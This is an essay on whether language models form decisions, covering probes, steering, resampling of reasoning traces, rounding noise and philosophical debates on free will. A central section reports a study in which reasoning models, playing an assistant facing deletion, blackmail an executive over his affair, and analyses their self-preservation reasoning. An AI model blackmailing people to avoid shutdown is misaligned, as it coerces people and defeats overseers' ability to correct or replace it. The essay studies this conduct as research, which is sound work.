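If a decision is an internal state of commitment, that state has to exist before the action, help cause it, and survive small disturbances. A probe tests whether the state exists beforehand, and steering tests whether it helps cause the action. Testing whether it survives disturbances requires small changes that are not aimed at the action, such as rounding noise.

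| Experiment | Precedes the action | Causes the action | Resists small disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Yes for most prompts, but with no text-only comparison | Partly, since the push also acted during the reasoning | Not tested directly, but unrelated pushes flipped nothing |
| Cox and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | Yes, but weakly on logic puzzles | Partly, for the same reason | Not tested directly, and strong random pushes flipped some answers |
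| Cox and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B | Clearly only on anachronisms | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Mendi and Bent, Qwen3-8B with reasoning | Barely | Not tested | Not tested |

The control with unrelated pushes is the best evidence for the third requirement, because those pushes were large and changed no action. But if each control used 100 prompts, as the main tests did, the researchers could easily have missed a near-tie that occurs in 1% of prompts.

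Cox and colleagues also changed the reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a subtly wrong argument changed between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms. They describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them. This doesn't count against commitment, since a person who has made up her mind may still change it when she hears a new argument.

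### A tendency or a commitment

Suppose a probe gives 100 prompts an 80% probability of a tool call, and 80 of them end in one. The model could have been firmly committed to one action on each prompt, or it could have had the same tendency on all of them, with the reasoning determining what happened each time. The same ambiguity applies to the 25% of trades in which Mythos 5.1 chose a welfare change. Running each prompt many times would distinguish the two. A committed model would take the same action on nearly every run of a prompt, while a model with only a tendency would call the tool in about eight runs out of ten. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues report such a test.

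Some of the steering results look more like a change in the model's general tendency to call tools. Chen and colleagues extracted one direction from prompts with three tools, and pushing against it also suppressed calls to six other tools, including translation and email. A state that encodes "call the weather service for this request" probably would not transfer so widely. Pushing Qwen3-4B towards calling tools mostly added searches on obscure factual questions that it could not answer alone. The push seems to have made the model more likely to call a tool, while information about the question still affected whether it called one.

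A probe can also detect information that the model never acts on. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a tool as necessary for a question if a model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Probes on the activations could often predict both whether a tool was necessary and whether the model would call it, but late in the network the directions for the two were almost at right angles. Depending on the model, 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions had a mismatch between whether the tool was necessary and whether the model called it.

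Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a signal that predicted wrong solutions to mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.95. They tried four ways of using it, which improved accuracy only slightly, if at all. They compare the signal to a thermometer because it can detect errors but can't correct them.

### A large push and a rounding error

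Steering can change a model's action even when its options were not close to tied, if the push to its activations is large enough and in the right direction. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered which tool a model called with a single push at the end of the prompt. In eight models, this switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs of tools. Random pushes of the same length switched at most 3 of 210 pairs. As a directed push grew gradually, the activations changed smoothly, but the call switched at a single point. Finding such a point shows that the action depends on the direction of the push, but the model's state may have started far from that point.

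Rounding noise is tiny and not aimed at any outcome, so it matters only very close to a boundary. If rounding could shift a probe's weighted sum by at most 0.01, only prompts with probabilities between about 0.4975 and 0.5025 could cross the probe's threshold. The probe gave the "Baby Shark" prompt a probability of 0.16, which corresponds to a sum of about −1.7. Steering flipped the action on that prompt, but a rounding error of 0.01 would be far too small to move the sum across the threshold.

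Prompts with probabilities close to 0.5 are the most relevant to rounding, but neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues report separate results for them. *Therefore I am. I Think* gives probabilities for only four prompts. The one nearest the threshold, at 0.16, flipped, and one at 0.0000000075 did not. Four illustrative examples can't establish a pattern.

In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, unsteered reasoning was longer on average for prompts where steering changed the action than for prompts where it didn't. For Qwen on When2Call, unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens on prompts where steering added a call and 158 on prompts where it failed to. The models may have written more about borderline requests, which would also be easier to flip, but longer reasoning also gave steering more tokens to act on.

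Wu and colleagues found that tool calls were more often wrong when a request's activations were about equally close to those typical of two tools. The difference in closeness distinguished wrong calls from correct ones with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.78, although each model made only 13 to 61 errors. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) links small margins to flipped answers in models that read images, and proposes steering only at tokens where the margin is small.

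A prompt at the probe's threshold is consistent with the commitment account, since the model can be considered undecided at that point and may commit later. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's predictions matched the action almost perfectly. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at that stage may only be detecting the conclusion the model has just written. But writing a conclusion can itself commit the model, as with the recommendation of a flat.

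A near-tie inside the reasoning is a harder case for the account. If rounding determines whether the model writes "So", which leads to a tool call, or "Wait", which leads to none, either action may soon meet all three requirements. A rounding error would then have determined which commitment the model formed, as with the flats.

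## A blackmail decision resampled sentence by sentence

Researchers can use *resampling* to measure whether "So" and "Wait" lead a model to different actions. They keep the text up to a chosen point, let the model write the rest many times with random sampling, and count how often each outcome follows. This estimates how far the text so far has settled the outcome, which the margin at one token can't show because it describes only the next word. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to models that blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown.

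### Seven minutes before the shutdown

In the scenario, adapted from an earlier one by Anthropic, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional consulting firm. An automatic message tells Alex to read the firm's new emails and answer the urgent ones. The emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 pm, and the session starts at 4:53. Only Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, can stop the wipe, and other emails show that he is having an affair. The prompt never suggests blackmail, but it tells Alex to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

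Macar and his co-authors used four reasoning models: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-R1 and a Nemotron model based on Llama. They collected 20 *traces*, or written chains of reasoning, from each model, all ending in blackmail. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence of a trace at temperature 0.7, so a trace of 100 sentences would need 10,000. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

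It also labelled the sentences of the reasoning by function. It classified "My primary goal is survival" as self-preservation, a remark about Kyle's affair as identifying leverage, and a proposal to threaten him by email as generating a plan.

### Sentences that come back

The simplest test of a sentence compares the outcomes when it is present with the outcomes when the model writes something different in its place. But a model that loses a sentence often writes the same thing again a little later, and then the comparison doesn't show what would happen without the idea. The researchers therefore removed the idea repeatedly:

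1. They resampled the trace from the position of the sentence.
2. They searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it was close enough, they resampled again from that point.
4. They stopped when no close match appeared, and counted how many times the idea had returned.

This count is the sentence's *resilience*. To measure the sentence's effect, they used only continuations from which its idea had disappeared completely. They compared the six outcomes with and without the idea using KL divergence, which the GPT-2 experiments used to compare next-token probabilities.

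Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. They also had a tiny effect on the outcome, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. If the only possible outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, and blackmail followed half the time, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a change of just under four percentage points. Sentences that generated a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences rationalize the blackmail more than they cause it.

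That inference is open to two objections. Removing a sentence about survival doesn't remove the facts that make survival an issue, since the model can still read that it has seven minutes left. And because every trace ended in blackmail, some of these sentences may have come when the outcome was already almost certain and no sentence could have changed it much. The researchers partly answer the second objection with another test, where inserting self-preservation sentences at various points also made almost no difference. They call the result a null finding and acknowledge that a motive could affect the model internally without appearing in its text.

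In the insertion tests, a sentence's effect also depended on where it came from. When the researchers inserted doubts or ethical concerns that were handwritten or taken from other traces, the blackmail rate barely changed. When they instead sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept one that expressed the same kind of concern, the rate fell much further, in some cases to zero. The model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the sampled ones. Experiments that replace a model's reasoning with text from elsewhere, as some of the tests of early commitment did, may therefore underestimate how much the model's own reasoning affects its decision.

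### Why one trace is not enough

A reasoning model that samples its words could write many different traces after the same prompt, and Macar and colleagues argue that researchers should explain this whole distribution. A single trace contains the sentences that led to its answer, but reading it doesn't show which of them mattered.

They illustrate this with a study in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. It said yes 46.3% of the time on average across eight prompts. When its reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99% of the time, yet that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of yes answers by as much as 7.5 percentage points.

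An influence can also be spread over a whole trace. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers selected 40 traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied longer and longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and resampled the rest 100 times after each sentence. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. When that happens, it would be a mistake to look for the moment when the model decided.

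### Tokens where the answer forks

The method goes back to *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), in which Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for *forking tokens*, individual tokens that change the outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question under greedy decoding. At every position in that answer, they sampled 30 continuations from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. Another model extracted the final answers. They weighted these by the probabilities of the tokens and continuations to estimate how likely each final answer was at every position.

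In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation after that gave the answer as Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Some forks were less obvious. In a mathematics problem, the answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

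Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions from each of seven tasks with a statistical model that detects sudden changes. It found at least one change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general-knowledge questions and none of the answers about coin flips. When it found no change, the language model had usually favoured one answer throughout.

They suggest that people usually plan what they will say, while a language model may decide as it goes. Someone who says that Billy woke up in a "hole" when she meant "hotel" will correct herself, but a model may continue with a story about a hole. This fits the question about the actress, where the fork turned a likely correct answer into a confident error. But it doesn't fit every answer, since the model was often confident from the start and probes can predict some actions before the reasoning begins.

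### How many runs are enough?

Resampling only estimates a rate. If the true rate is $p$ and researchers make $n$ independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This *sampling error* comes from having too few runs. It is different from rounding noise and from sampling noise, which is the variation between runs. The table gives approximate values for a true rate of 50%, where the error is largest. The last column shows how far apart two estimated rates must be for the difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold.

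| Runs | Standard error | 95% margin for one rate | Difference needed between two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 31 points | 44 points |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 18 points | 25 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 10 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| 9,604 | 0.5 points | 1 point | 1.4 points |

So with 100 runs, researchers can detect a sentence that changes the blackmail rate from 50% to 80%, but not one that changes it to 54%. If a self-preservation sentence has a small measured effect, it is hard to distinguish from no effect. Long traces also make false positives more likely. If researchers tested 200 sentences that had no effect, about ten would pass the 95% standard by chance.

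Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, found a way that takes less compute. They studied two models with 8 billion weights on 100 multiple-choice questions, collecting 1.77 billion tokens. With few runs, the estimated rates jumped up and down from one token to the next. With 1,000 runs per token on one question, the curve became smooth except at a few sharp forks, and the error shrank almost exactly as the formula predicts. Most of the jumps were therefore due to sampling error, not to the model being sensitive to every word.

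Between forks, neighbouring positions have nearly the same true rate, so researchers can combine their runs. Ten neighbouring tokens with 30 runs each give 300 runs, which reduces the standard error from 9.1 points to 2.9. Combining runs from both sides of a fork would blur the change in rate, so researchers first look for sudden changes and divide the answer there. They then average within each part, giving nearby tokens more weight.

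When the researchers resampled one of the models at every token, 30 smoothed runs gave estimates about as accurate as those from 7.3 times as many unsmoothed runs. When they resampled at every fourth token, 30 smoothed runs matched 3.3 times as many. Smoothing helped near moderate forks but made the estimates slightly worse at the largest ones, where accuracy matters most for finding a decision. Resampling only every 16 tokens missed most of the forks.

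### When rounding selects the branch

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a near-tie in a recipe. After "sugar, flour, and", the next word is "eggs" with a probability of 50.0% or "butter" with 49.9%. Whether a rounding error at a near-tie like this changes more than the wording depends on how the text continues after each word.

| | Both branches end the same way | The branches end differently |
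|---|---|---|
| **Near-tie** | Rounding can change the wording | Rounding can change the outcome |
| **Wide margin** | Rounding changes nothing | Rounding cannot reach the other branch |

Most forking tokens probably aren't near-ties. In a physics question that Bigelow and colleagues examined in 2024, the answer depended on whether the model wrote "9", with a probability of 54%, or "8", with 29%. The logit gap was about 0.62, or five bfloat16 steps if the logits lay between 16 and 32. For a token with a probability of 5%, the gap to the most likely token can be almost three logits. Rounding will almost never close a gap that large, although sampling will sometimes select the less likely token.

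When the top two words at a fork have nearly equal logits, a rounding error has a much larger effect under greedy decoding than under sampling. Suppose "So" and "Wait" have equal logits, and blackmail follows "So" in 80% of sampled continuations and "Wait" in 20%. At temperature 1, the overall blackmail rate is 50%. A rounding error that puts the logit of "So" ahead by 0.125 raises its probability to 53.1% and the overall rate to 51.9%, a change too small to detect reliably even with 1,000 runs. Under greedy decoding, the same error determines which word the model writes. If the greedy continuation of "So" ends in blackmail and that of "Wait" doesn't, the error also determines whether the model blackmails Kyle.

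Neither the blackmail study nor the 2024 study of forking tokens tested rounding, so we don't know how often this happens.

### Changing the prompt instead of the reasoning

Resampling from a sentence shows where in a trace the outcome became settled, but not which fact in the prompt made that outcome likely. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellowship programme built CHIVE, a system that tests the effect of such facts. CHIVE samples 30 responses to a prompt, and an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples 30 new responses to each version and measures how much the rate of that behaviour changes.

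In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called "randomNum(max, min)". With inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses had the error. The names "max" and "min" had misled the model, although they don't affect what the function does.

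Another model, Qwen3-8B, had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its reasoning it described the show as famous. But when CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who read only one trace would have thought the model picked the show for its fame, and would have missed the effect of its position in the list.

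Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether tools that read a model's activations could help predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some tests it could also use one of three tools. *Activation oracles* answer questions about activations, *natural-language autoencoders* describe them in words, and *sparse autoencoders* break them into features with short labels. The table gives the AUC scores on 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

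| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause in only 3 of 479 cases.

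The activations may still contain the information despite this result. The tools could only read activations. The test excluded steering and activation patching because letting the predictor change activations would have come close to running the experiment itself. In a summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on read-only tools as only suggestive. One such claim would be that a model blackmailed Kyle because it wanted to survive, which implies that it would have acted differently without that desire.

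CHIVE also avoids the cases closest to a near-tie. It counted an edit as effective only if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if the rate changed by at most 15. With 30 responses for each version and a true rate of 50%, sampling error alone would produce a 50-point change less than 0.1% of the time. With 10 responses, as in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reuses the system, this would happen about 4% of the time. The main CHIVE tests also left out unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit. Including those cases didn't make the tools useful, but the researchers doubt that anyone could currently predict them.

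### One run sends the email

Even a successful CHIVE explanation only explains a rate. The names "max" and "min" explain why Gemma was usually wrong, but not why 4 of the 30 responses avoided the error. One objection to treating the distribution as the thing to explain is that Kyle receives one email from one run. The threat in that email is just as serious even if 60 of 100 continuations would have ended with a polite appeal. Joshi and colleagues strongly favour the distributional view, but they note that people typically run a model once per input and cannot easily average over many runs.

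Defenders of the distributional view can reply that a single run is weak evidence of what the model will do next time. A model that blackmails in 1% of runs will pass a single test 99% of the time but send about 100 threats in 10,000 runs. The rate matters more than any one trace to anyone deciding whether to deploy the model.

Resampling can also show where an individual run became committed to blackmail, because it keeps that run's text fixed up to the chosen point. Suppose 40% of continuations end in blackmail when resampling starts after any one of the first 30 sentences of a trace. At sentence 31 the model writes that it will threaten Kyle, and the share rises to 95%. This run became committed at sentence 31, while another run might have become committed earlier or not at all. But if the words of sentence 31 were nearly tied with the alternatives, the rates don't explain why the model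 wrote that sentence rather than a more harmless one.

The objection is stronger when the deployed system doesn't sample. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, a service always gives the same reply to a given prompt, so a 40% blackmail rate at temperature 0.7 doesn't measure how likely the service is to blackmail. The rate may still indicate how easily a small change to the prompt could produce a different ending. Without those kernels, how often the service gives each reply depends on the server's traffic, as with the Feynman answers. Researchers need to specify the temperature and the system that produced a rate before attributing it to the model.

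The distribution of outcomes explains the email well only if it strongly favors blackmail. If 99 of 100 runs from the original prompt end in blackmail, the exact path hardly matters. If only 50 do, the threat Kyle received also depended on what happened in that run, including any random draw or rounding error at a point where the run could have gone either way.

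## Replayed choices and the argument from chance

In his essay *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), Peter van Inwagen imagined God repeatedly returning the universe to the moment before a person's choice and letting events run again. He argued that if the choice differs between replays, it seems to be a matter of chance and therefore not free. The argument also seems to apply to a language model that gives different answers to identical requests.

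### Alice and the thousand replays

Alice has strong reasons to tell the truth and strong reasons to lie, and neither the past nor the laws of nature determine which she will do. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the essay's figures for replays of her choice. After about a hundred replays she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after about a thousand the counts are 493 and 508. Van Inwagen thinks anyone who watched this would become convinced that the next replay was a matter of chance. The original choice was no different from the replays, so it must have been a matter of chance too.

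Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle at a definite number as the replays continue.
2. If the proportion would settle, lying had a definite objective probability before she chose. (An objective probability is a fact about the world, and would remain even if we knew everything about Alice.)
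3. An act that has a definite objective probability beforehand is not free.

It follows that no undetermined act is free. This is a problem for *libertarians*, who believe that people have free will and that it requires undetermined choices. Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, thinks the argument must contain a mistake but cannot find one, which is why he calls free will a mystery.

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, defends a version of it with two machines. The first uses quantum events to light a red or a white lamp with equal probability. Clara can bet on the red lamp by switching the machine on, but she can't control which lamp lights. Scientists have hidden the second machine in her head. When it works, it scrambles the signals behind her decision, so she has a 50% chance of accepting the bet. When it fails, she deliberates normally,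 and her chance of accepting happens to be 50% too. Shabo asks what makes her decision up to her when the second machine fails, since nothing before the decision differs between the replays in which she accepts and those in which she declines.

### Torn decisions

Libertarians have replied by examining how people choose when they are torn between options. Kane (2021), in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, describes John, who badly needs money and is thinking of stealing from a church poor box. John leans towards theft but has moral doubts, and Kane suggests that this conflict creates indeterminacy in his brain. His effort to choose theft may therefore fail. If it succeeds, he has still chosen theft on purpose and for his own reasons, despite the indeterminacy.

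If the effort fails, John makes no choice yet and goes on thinking, rather than choosing honesty. Kane therefore denies that exactly the same deliberation could end in theft in one replay and in honesty in the next. This makes the case less strange than Alice's, but some of the problem remains. In one replay John steals now, while in another he thinks again and may decide never to steal, and nothing in his earlier thoughts explains the difference.

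Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, defines a *torn decision* as one in which a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. Taking one of several identical soup cans doesn't count, because the shopper doesn't feel torn. His example is Ralph, who orders chocolate pie but could as easily have ordered apple. Suppose that just before Ralph chose, each pie had a probability of about 50%, and that nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought influenced which he chose. Then Ralph settled the matter by consciously choosing, and nothing made him choose as he did. For Balaguer, this indeterminacy protects Ralph's control by excluding outside influences, such as an unconscious compulsion to order chocolate.

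The philosopher Derk Pereboom has objected that on this account nothing, not even Ralph, caused the choice of chocolate *rather than* apple. Balaguer replies that Ralph may lack some stronger kind of control, but that the kind he has is still worth wanting.

### Three people who could help

Another reply is that replays can have different outcomes without showing any loss of control. Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, imagines three people on their way to important meetings who see someone being attacked. All three stop to help, but when God replays the moment, the results differ from person to person.

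| Person | What the person judges best | Replays in which the person helps |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | The reasons are about equal | About half |
| Jan | Helping, by a wide margin | About half |
| Stan | Helping, by a wide margin | 978 of 1,000 |

Jan and Anne each help in half of the replays and go to the meeting in the other half. Only Jan would be horrified to learn this, because she has resolved to help people in need. Anne is torn, so we should expect an even split if her evaluation controls her behaviour. Cogley thinks control depends on how well the pattern of choices fits the person's reasons. He concedes that Anne cannot select exactly which of the two things she does, but thinks she has all the control anyone in her position could have.

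Cogley's comparison will not persuade someone who finds Anne's choice too chancy to be free. Hartman, in *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, observes that the usual replies accept the replays and deny only that they make the choice unfree, so the debate ends in conflicting intuitions. The comparison is still useful because it gives a way to tell a torn agent from a weak-willed one when both act the same way half the time.

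### Do the proportions have to settle?

Buchak herself objects to the first premise. When a coin is tossed repeatedly, the proportion of heads settles because of the law of large numbers, which applies to repeated trials that all have the same probability. The argument was supposed to establish that Alice's choice has a probability, so it cannot assume one. She might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90 and tell the truth in the next 900. The share of lies would be 10% after ten replays, 91% after a hundred and about 9% after a thousand, and if the pattern continued, it would never settle.

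Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts this point but thinks it doesn't help libertarians much. If Alice is rational and has much stronger reasons to tell the truth, those reasons should make her more likely to tell it. It is hard to see how they could do so without raising an objective probability, even a vague one. A choice with a probability of "about 0.7" seems no freer than one with a probability of exactly 0.7. Schlosser allows that Alice has some control, because her reasons influence what she does, but she seems to lack control over whether she does one thing rather than the other.

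### Replaying a model

Sampling from a model satisfies Buchak's first premise by design, because the program draws from fixed probabilities and the proportions settle over many draws. But the program usually makes these draws using a formula that generates random-looking numbers from a starting value, called the seed. If God reset the server along with everything else, the formula would produce the same numbers, and the model would produce the same text.

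Rounding noise differs from Alice's case in the same way. Suppose God returned the universe to the moment before one of the 1,000 requests about Richard Feynman. The same requests would form the same batch and produce the same rounding errors, so if the model answered "Queens" the first time, it would answer "Queens" in every replay. Some replays might differ if another user's decision to press a key was undetermined, but then the undetermined event would be that person's decision, not an event in the model.

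The 1,000 requests got different answers because they arrived in different circumstances. Cogley contrasts van Inwagen's replays, which keep everything the same, with the method of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who ask how a person would act in relevantly *similar* situations. Repeated model runs belong with the second method. They show how an answer varies with conditions the user cannot see, but not that anything was undetermined.

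The share of each answer also doesn't have to converge to a fixed value, because it depends on the server's traffic. Buchak's alternating sequence seems bizarre for Alice, but a server whose quiet and busy periods keep getting longer could produce something like it.

Balaguer's defence of Ralph doesn't carry over to these cases either. It requires that nothing outside Ralph's reasons influence which pie he chooses, but batch size is an outside influence on which token the model selects. Fischer describes a closer case, in which a machine can interfere with a woman's choice to raise her hand. Half the time the machine does nothing, and half the time it stimulates her brain so that she doesn't choose to raise it. Fischer thinks she is responsible for raising her hand when the machine does nothing, even though she would raise it in only half of the replays. Rounding that leaves the leading token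 in front is like the machine doing nothing. So if an answer would have changed in another batch, that doesn't necessarily mean noise produced it in this one. Cogley points out that Fischer's machine prevents a choice, while in van Inwagen's replays Alice herself chooses differently. Rounding doesn't prevent the model from answering, so the comparison is imperfect here too.

Even if the analogy were perfect, we would learn little from it about whether a model decides. Van Inwagen (2009) writes in *Metaphysics* that having free will means that when we decide between forks in the road, we are at least sometimes able to take more than one of them. On this definition, a person without free will could still decide. If the rollback argument succeeds, Alice's truthfulness was not free, but she still weighed her reasons and told the truth on purpose. Shabo likewise considers it coherent to say that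 someone made a choice but had no choice about which one she made.

### What sampling adds to Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. He says responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and answer for it. Such an agent needs both *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity to regard its actions as its own. Keshet holds that having both amounts to free will in the sense that matters for responsibility, and that models have neither.

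A state has intentionality if it is about something. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and the thought means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that wrongly displays 22°C is broken, not mistaken, and its display is about the temperature only because people read it that way. Keshet calls this *derived* intentionality and thinks a model's output has no other kind.

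Keshet argues that randomness makes a result indeterminate without making anyone its author. This is surely correct, since a lottery machine doesn't choose the winning numbers. The same applies to sampling, even though it may look like choosing between alternatives because identical prompts can produce different outputs. Keshet lists greedy decoding as a sampling method, although it makes no random draw, so he evidently doesn't think that removing the draw would make the model choose.

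The argument doesn't depend on noise. If a model runs with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels and always gives the same reply to the same prompt, every premise still applies, and so does the conclusion. Now suppose a being has intrinsic intentionality and owns its actions, but a little noise affects its close decisions. Keshet says free will does not depend on indeterminism as such, and by his conditions this being could still be responsible. The point about sampling rebuts only the view that variation is choice.

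The argument therefore depends on the claim that models lack both capacities. Keshet supports that claim with John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding, and with Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. He also appeals to how models learn, but his statement that sampling plays no part in training is out of date. In reinforcement learning, models train on answers they have sampled. This weakens the view that they only imitate human text, though it doesn't show that they understand anything.

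Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a belief could exist in silicon as well as in neurons. Keshet replies that equivalence in inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree, because the causal roles they mean include relations among internal states, which can differ between two systems with the same outputs. The reply is stronger against views that consider only behaviour.

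Keshet's answer to compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if every action is determined, matters more here. He accepts that free actions may have deterministic causes, provided the agent responds to reasons and can regard its actions as its own. But he says a model doesn't respond to reasons, because statistical correlations govern its behaviour. A system could respond to reasons through learned correlations, though, much as a person does through neurons. Whether a given model does is partly an empirical question. Freedman and Toni's tests, which removed attributes from the prompt, suggest that GPT-5-mini responds to the facts at least to some extent. Keshet could fairly reply that responding to a fact isn't the same as recognizing it *as* a reason, and no experiment of this kind can settle whether a model does that.

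Philosophers who disagree with Keshet about models still share his view of noise. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives, rather than look for indeterministic algorithms or unpredictable behaviour. Frank Martela, whose study is described in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, draws on Dennett and List and concludes that two agents built on language models pass such a test. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's criteria are necessary but not sufficient. It distinguishes functional autonomy from a stronger free will, which would require an agent to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values.

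### Noise as a step towards agency

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of noise in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025). They study artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce features of living things in machines, and think a model's unpredictability might bring it closer to lifelike agency. On their account, rounding errors vary because parallel hardware carries out operations in an arbitrary order, and the chaotic dynamics of a deep network amplify the differences, so nobody can repeat the course of a conversation.

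They call such a process "mortal". An ordinary program can be stopped, copied and restarted without loss, and some theorists conclude that nothing can matter to it. An organism has to keep itself going and has only one life. Karelin and colleagues also argue that if everything is predetermined, meaning cannot affect behaviour. They cite older robotics work in which adding noise during simulated training produced controllers that coped better with the real world, and they wonder whether noise has helped language models in a similar way.

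The claim about meaning seems too strong. In a deterministic model, changing "Mary gave John a drink" to "John gave Mary a drink" can change the name the model predicts next. That change is reliable because the computation is repeatable, and noise would only make it less reliable.

Their account of where the noise comes from is also contested. Thinking Machines Lab traced the different Feynman answers to changes in batch size, not to an arbitrary order of operations. If that is right, an operator who kept a log of the batches could repeat any conversation. It would be odd if keeping that log reduced the model's agency, since the log would not change the conversation.

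The network also amplifies rounding noise less than the word "chaotic" suggests, at least in ordinary decoding, where Islam and colleagues measured a drift in Llama far smaller than the average margin.

Karelin and colleagues propose that a system approaches lifelike complexity if it has intrinsic, irreducible randomness and still produces meaningful output suited to its context. They say a system fails this test if its randomness can be removed without affecting its behaviour, because the randomness then plays no constructive role. They claim only that some language models may pass.

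Deterministic inference comes close to carrying out this test. With batch-invariant kernels, which remove this noise, 80 different answers about Feynman became one. It is more reasonable to judge "behaviour" by the model's ability to produce meaningful, fitting answers than by the exact text, because if the exact text counted, any random misprint would be constructive. Nothing in the Feynman experiment suggests that the model lost any of that ability. Qwen's accuracy on grade-school mathematics also stayed almost the same under different server loads, so the particular pattern of noise contributed little or nothing to its competence. Rounding noise in inference therefore fails the proposed test.

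A defender could say that variety is valuable, since someone who asks for ten story ideas doesn't want the same one ten times. But sampling can provide that variety, and with deterministic kernels and a recorded seed, every story would be repeatable. The test requires irreducible noise, so this useful noise doesn't meet it.

Training might be different, because noise could help a model learn even if the finished model doesn't need it. The evidence for this is thinner and mixed. Random methods are common in training and often help, but in the one comparison by Xin and colleagues, reinforcement learning went better when the trainer and the server produced bit-for-bit identical results. Karelin and colleagues also note that accepting some indeterminism makes large models more efficient, but that efficiency comes from fast kernels that happen to be noisy, so it doesn't show that the noise itself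 helps.

### Reasons before the last step

Compatibilists have a simpler way to deal with chance. According to Fischer and Ravizza, whether someone controls an action depends, roughly, on how the process that produced it would have worked in similar situations. If Alice would have told the truth if the lie were more harmful, and would have lied if it saved a life, then her choice responds to reasons, and it may still do so if a little chance enters at the end.

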